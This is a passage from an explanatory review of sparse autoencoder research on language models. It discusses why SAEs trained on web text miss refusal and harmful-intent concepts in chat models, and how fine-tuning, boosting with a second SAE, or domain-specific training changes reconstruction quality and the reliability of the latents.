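The refusal result could also have a second cause, which the November experiments don't separate from the rarity of harmful requests. The refusal direction comes from the last token of a prompt, and such tokens are more common in chat data. Zheng and colleagues report an average of about 70 tokens per prompt and 215 per response, so a user's turn ends roughly once every 285 tokens. Each Pile passage has only one such ending, however long it is. The Pile SAE may therefore have been trained on too few of these endings, whatever their subject. Training an SAE on chat data without the harmful conversations would help show which kind of rarity matters more.

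If the team's explanation is right, a wide enough SAE trained on web text should include a refusal latent. Kissane and colleagues suggested checking this with existing SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents, but left it for future work.

### One small model and one run per text

Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat was a very small model even in 2024, and the team trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text. They acknowledge that a more rigorous study would vary the sparsity penalty and the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

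The random seed can greatly affect which concepts an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret, so a single run can miss concepts that another would find.

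Paulo and Belrose also found that latents appearing in only one run tended to be rarely active. A refusal latent in an SAE trained on the Pile would probably be rarely active too, so a second run on the Pile might have produced one by chance.

Two findings suggest that chance is not the main explanation. First, the plain type of SAE that Kissane and colleagues used learns more consistent latents across runs than TopK SAEs do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. With about 60 latents active per token, 81% were stable in plain SAEs and 52% in TopK SAEs, although the plain SAEs had worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance against 89%. Second, the chat-text advantage appeared in three separate SAEs: the original,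 the one trained only on instructions, and the one trained on the base model. All three comparisons rely on the same Pile SAE, though, so repeating that run would be the most useful check.

The base-model comparison may be less reliable than the others, because the training text can also affect how much the seed matters. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 2.8B, a base model. Two runs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when the training text came from the model itself, but only 13% when it came from FLAN, a dataset of instructions. The researchers attribute the drop to FLAN's text being unlike anything the base model had learned from. The effect was smaller on Pythia 1.4B, where the share fell from 71% to 61%.

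A later test on a larger model gives some support to the November result. Galichin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model using a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the base model with web text. They picked the latents whose activations rose most on harmful instructions, then refitted the coefficients.

| Number of latents | Relative error | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
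|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.811 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.738 | 0.51 |

So a web-text SAE of a newer type, with twice as many latents, also describes refusal poorly. Krzyzanowski had noticed the same problem with a GemmaScope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and this led to the November study. But neither result shows that the training text causes the problem. Galichin and colleagues had trained SAEs on chat text for their reconstruction tests, but did not include one here.

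Their method may also make the SAE look worse than it is, because it allowed only positive coefficients and chose latents that were more active on harmful instructions. In the November study, one of the top three latents in each SAE was negative, meaning it was active on harmless instructions, and this method would have left it out. The latents can also be useful even when the similarity is low. In one of two tests of behaviour, the direction built from 64 latents influenced refusal about as much as the true direction.

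### Does an SAE describe the model or the text?

If the latents change with the training text, they may reflect the text more than the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this argument more generally. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. An SAE trained on one layer may find the first kind and miss the second.

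The post gives the example of a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, because they are computed from the data, and an SAE could assign latents to different parts of it even though the model does not use it. Apollo Research considers the dataset dependence of SAEs a related concern, since a model presumably has the same features whatever text people use to study it.

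The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and the data contain red and blue squares and circles. An SAE can describe each object with two latents, such as "red" and "square", or with one, such as "red square". The penalty favours the single latent, even if later layers read colour and shape independently. The chat-text latent for harmful requests with sexual content might be a similar combination, learned because such requests are common in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

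Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence for the worry in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with weights replaced by random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so a latent that people can easily interpret does not necessarily reflect anything the model has learned.

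But Heap and colleagues found that the latents from random models were simpler. They tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas latents from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. Specific tokens can't explain the refusal latents, because the template markers at the end of a prompt are the same for harmful and harmless requests. Any difference at that position must come from earlier in the prompt. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents that were stable across seeds disappeared.

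Another way to test a latent, recommended by several commenters on the Apollo post, is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Kissane and colleagues did this for refusal. One respondent in the same discussion accepted that such tests give some evidence that a latent has a causal role, but called them "not ambitious enough". A latent that only points in nearly the same direction as a true feature could also pass.

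The November result is better evidence that SAEs miss concepts the model uses than that they contain latents for concepts it doesn't use. The refusal direction comes from the model's own activations and affects its behaviour, but the Pile SAE had no good latent for it. An SAE could have this gap even if all its latents matched something the model uses. The experiments can't show whether they all do, because they covered only the latents most relevant to refusal. Paulo and Belrose conclude from their work on seeds that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its dictionary shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features. On that view, it is reasonable to choose the training text to suit the question, but a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

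## Adapting an autoencoder with a little new data

Training a new SAE for every question, on text chosen to suit it, would take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning an existing SAE on activations from the new model or the new text takes less.

### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

After finding that the Mistral-7B base SAE could not reconstruct the chat model's large activations, Kissane and colleagues continued training it on the chat model's activations in July 2024. They used 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train each SAE from scratch. They then tested three SAEs on the chat model with the large activations included.

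| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 | 724,350 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 | 1,189 |
| Chat, trained from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 | 1,054 |

Most of the improvement comes from fixing errors on the large activations. With those activations filtered out, the unchanged base SAE had an error of 1,327 and an added loss of 0.10. Relative to that baseline, fine-tuning closed about half the error gap to the chat SAE and left the added loss about the same. The fine-tuned SAE used about a third fewer active latents, so the real gain is probably somewhat larger.

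Fine-tuning reduced the amount of data much more than the number of training steps. The team updated the SAE after every 256 tokens during fine-tuning, instead of every 4,096, so 5 million tokens gave about 20,000 updates, a tenth of the original number. This was their first attempt on Mistral, and they expected better settings to improve the result.

The experiment tested only the change of model, because the new training text still came from the Pile. Kissane and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on instructions and the chat model's own replies as a next step. They did not check whether the latents were interpretable after fine-tuning or had kept their original meanings.

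### A test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Conmy and Nanda, reported several ways to adapt SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team had trained its original chat-model SAEs on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Kissane and colleagues had prepared their text in much the same way for the Qwen SAE that lacked a good refusal latent.

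The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, regardless of whether the model refused. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using labelled examples. To test an SAE, the team gave the classifier the strengths of one or a few latents instead of the whole activation. If the SAE has a latent for harmful intent, that latent alone should be enough to identify harmful prompts.

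The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other sources. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the others. The best single latent from the original SAEs did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts.

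Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chat data. Both methods beat the original SAEs by about the same amount. These results, from a larger model and a newer type of SAE, support the November finding. But fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. A probe using around 20 latents fit the training prompts and handled similar ones, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on prompts from other sources. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to pick up coincidental patterns.

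The latents don't capture some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's performance on prompts from other sources fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance. It may have helped mainly by concentrating information the SAE already captured into fewer latents.

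More chat data might not close the rest of the gap. The SAEs may still lack some of the directions they need, which better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The team considers both explanations, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

The team also varied the fine-tuning by starting from either base-model SAEs or the original chat-model ones, resetting some latents to random values to make room for new concepts, and adding prompts from the probe's training set. None of this made a clear difference to the probes, though the team warns that its setup may be too noisy to detect one. Resetting latents did seem to make the SAEs less interpretable, according to automated scores that give more weight to frequently active latents.

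By default, they recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining text on a small amount of chat data. Kissane and colleagues proposed something similar in July. Fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, so the main argument for it is that it requires less training.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to represent question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar differences before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, later got similar results on tasks like this with simple methods that don't use SAEs (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

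Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing these results and negative findings from other groups. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour. An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, while a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Their test therefore used a task that favours probes, although the team had chosen it partly because they expected SAEs to generalise better.

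### What developers now release

Google DeepMind used this method for its next set of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE for a base model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model. In its December announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) presented these as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour.

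For the fine-tuning text, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and had each Gemma model write its own replies. The replies in the November study's chat text came from other models. Training on a Gemma model's own replies should make the fine-tuned SAEs fit what that model does when it answers, including when it refuses. Starting from the base SAE also speeds up training and makes the two versions easier to compare.

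The paper offers little evidence about how well the fine-tuning worked. It states that moving an SAE from a base model to a chat model preserves reconstruction quality and the interpretability of the latents, but it cites the July report, which did not test interpretability. The comparison by Smith and colleagues supports this claim better. Most of the paper's own evaluations use pretraining text, and none compares a base SAE with its fine-tuned version on the chat model.

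Alibaba's Qwen team instead trained all the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* on its own pretraining data, using 0.5 billion tokens according to Alibaba Cloud. Qwen3.5-27B is the only chat model that *Qwen-Scope* covers, and the paper does not test how well the base SAEs reconstruct the activations of chat models.

SAEs trained this way can be useful while a model is being fine-tuned. Multilingual models sometimes slip into the wrong language, so the team identified latents for particular languages and penalised their activity during fine-tuning whenever the text was in another language. This cut the share of responses with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B. The latents evidently kept some connection to the model's behaviour as its weights changed, but this isn't evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

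In another experiment, the Qwen team used an SAE to find gaps in a set of safety training examples. A language model identified latents relevant to safety, and the team generated new examples to activate the ones the existing examples missed. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples gave 77.75% accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples. So an SAE trained on pretraining text can contain useful safety latents. The generated examples covered 99.74% of the target latents, but this figure only includes concepts in the SAE's dictionary, and the method can't be used to find gaps in the training examples for concepts the dictionary lacks.

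Users of these SAEs can't easily check for such omissions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* lists the training text of both Gemma Scope releases and of *Qwen-Scope* as proprietary, so outsiders can't count how often a concept appeared in it.

Large activations also remain a problem for users. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 excludes start-of-text, end-of-text and padding markers, while *Qwen-Scope* filters out activations with large norms but does not specify the threshold. Excluding these markers would not have been enough for the Mistral chat model, whose large activations were often on newlines.

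How researchers feed conversations to an SAE may also matter. Many join unrelated texts and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so the model can have text from one conversation in its context while processing another. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept each conversation whole when training SAEs for chat models. Their reconstruction error was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5.20 for the usual method.

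### Adding a second SAE

Fine-tuning can damage what an SAE already does well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a small second one to predict its error on a particular kind of text. The second SAE receives the same activation $x$, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

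$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}, \qquad \text{where } \hat{e} \text{ estimates } x - \hat{x}$$

The second SAE has 1,024 latents, and about five of them are active per token on the new text. Its decoder has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active. It therefore has almost no effect on ordinary text.

The researchers tested this on the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it improved explained variance on all three kinds of text they tried.

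| Text | Qwen2.5: original SAE | Qwen2.5: with second SAE | Llama 3.1: original SAE | Llama 3.1: with second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

They also compared the method with fine-tuning the whole SAE. After fine-tuning on UN debates, the Qwen SAE explained 85.0% of the variance on that text, compared with 77.4% when a second SAE was added. But the variance it explained on general text fell from 71.9% to 51.5%, and it used 81 active latents per token there instead of 50. Adding a second SAE left the variance explained on general text unchanged. Fine-tuning is therefore better when only the new text matters, while adding a second SAE is better for keeping the original dictionary and the existing descriptions of its latents.

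The damage from fine-tuning may depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Koriagin and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for each kind of text, 200 times as many as Kissane and colleagues. They also tried shorter fine-tuning and mixtures of general and specialised text, but adding a second SAE still gave the best balance between the two kinds of text.

A second SAE might help less with a concept like refusal than these scores suggest. In the November study, the Pile SAE captured part of the refusal direction but spread it over many latents. A second SAE would learn only the missing part, so the concept could remain scattered across the first SAE's latents. Koriagin and colleagues did not test their method on chat models, where this could be checked against a known refusal direction.

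### Training on one field alone

O'Neill and colleagues argue for giving up on general-purpose SAEs. They trained SAEs only on medical text, so every latent was available for medicine, and these SAEs explained more of the variance on medical text than Gemma Scope's did.

To see what each SAE had missed, the researchers tried to predict its reconstruction error from the original activation with a linear map. The error should be easier to predict this way if the model represents concepts as directions that the SAE has no latents for. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and less predictable, which suggests that these SAEs had found more of those directions.

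Their examples also show why a high interpretability score can be misleading. The score measures how well a latent's description predicts where it is active. The medical SAE's latent for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00. Among the Gemma Scope latents they examined on medical text, one for the word "often" scored 0.98 and one for forms of "get" scored 0.99. All three are easy to interpret, but a doctor could learn about the model's grasp of medicine only from the first.

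The medical SAEs needed little data, so training from scratch can take fairly little compute when the subject is narrow. It is less clear whether training from scratch is necessary. O'Neill and colleagues compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope as released, and fine-tuning Gemma Scope on the same medical text might have worked equally well.

### Better reconstruction comes before reliable latents

All these methods can improve reconstruction with less data than a general-purpose SAE normally requires, but Ghosh and colleagues found in October 2026 that the resulting latents may be less reliable. For plain SAEs, the type Kissane and colleagues used, on Gemma 2 2B, only 28% of latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 47% after 50 million.

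Looser matches were much more common, but they could be misleading. After 5 million tokens, 76% of the plain SAE's latents had a consistent partner in the reference, meaning that their encoder and decoder directions both pointed to the same reference latent. In one such pair with only moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical terms and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

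Small amounts of data were enough for some purposes. When Ghosh and colleagues tested how well a single latent could identify a concept chosen in advance, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as the reference, and sometimes better. Automated interpretability scores also did not consistently improve with more data. Someone who wants a latent for a known task may therefore need much less data than someone who wants to use the dictionary as a description of the model.

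Fine-tuning should need less data than these figures suggest, because it starts from a trained dictionary, whereas Ghosh and colleagues trained every SAE from scratch. Latents that already fit the chat model may need little change. The fine-tuned SAE may still miss concepts that the original lacked, because it has to learn those from the new data alone. If a concept appears once in every 100,000 tokens, a run of 5 million tokens contains about 50 examples of it, and the SAE could reconstruct activations almost as well without a latent for it.

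Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether latents are reproducible before drawing conclusions from individual ones. For a fine-tuned SAE, this would mean repeating the fine-tuning on a different sample of text and comparing the latents that changed. Including the unchanged latents would inflate the agreement, because both runs start from the same SAE.
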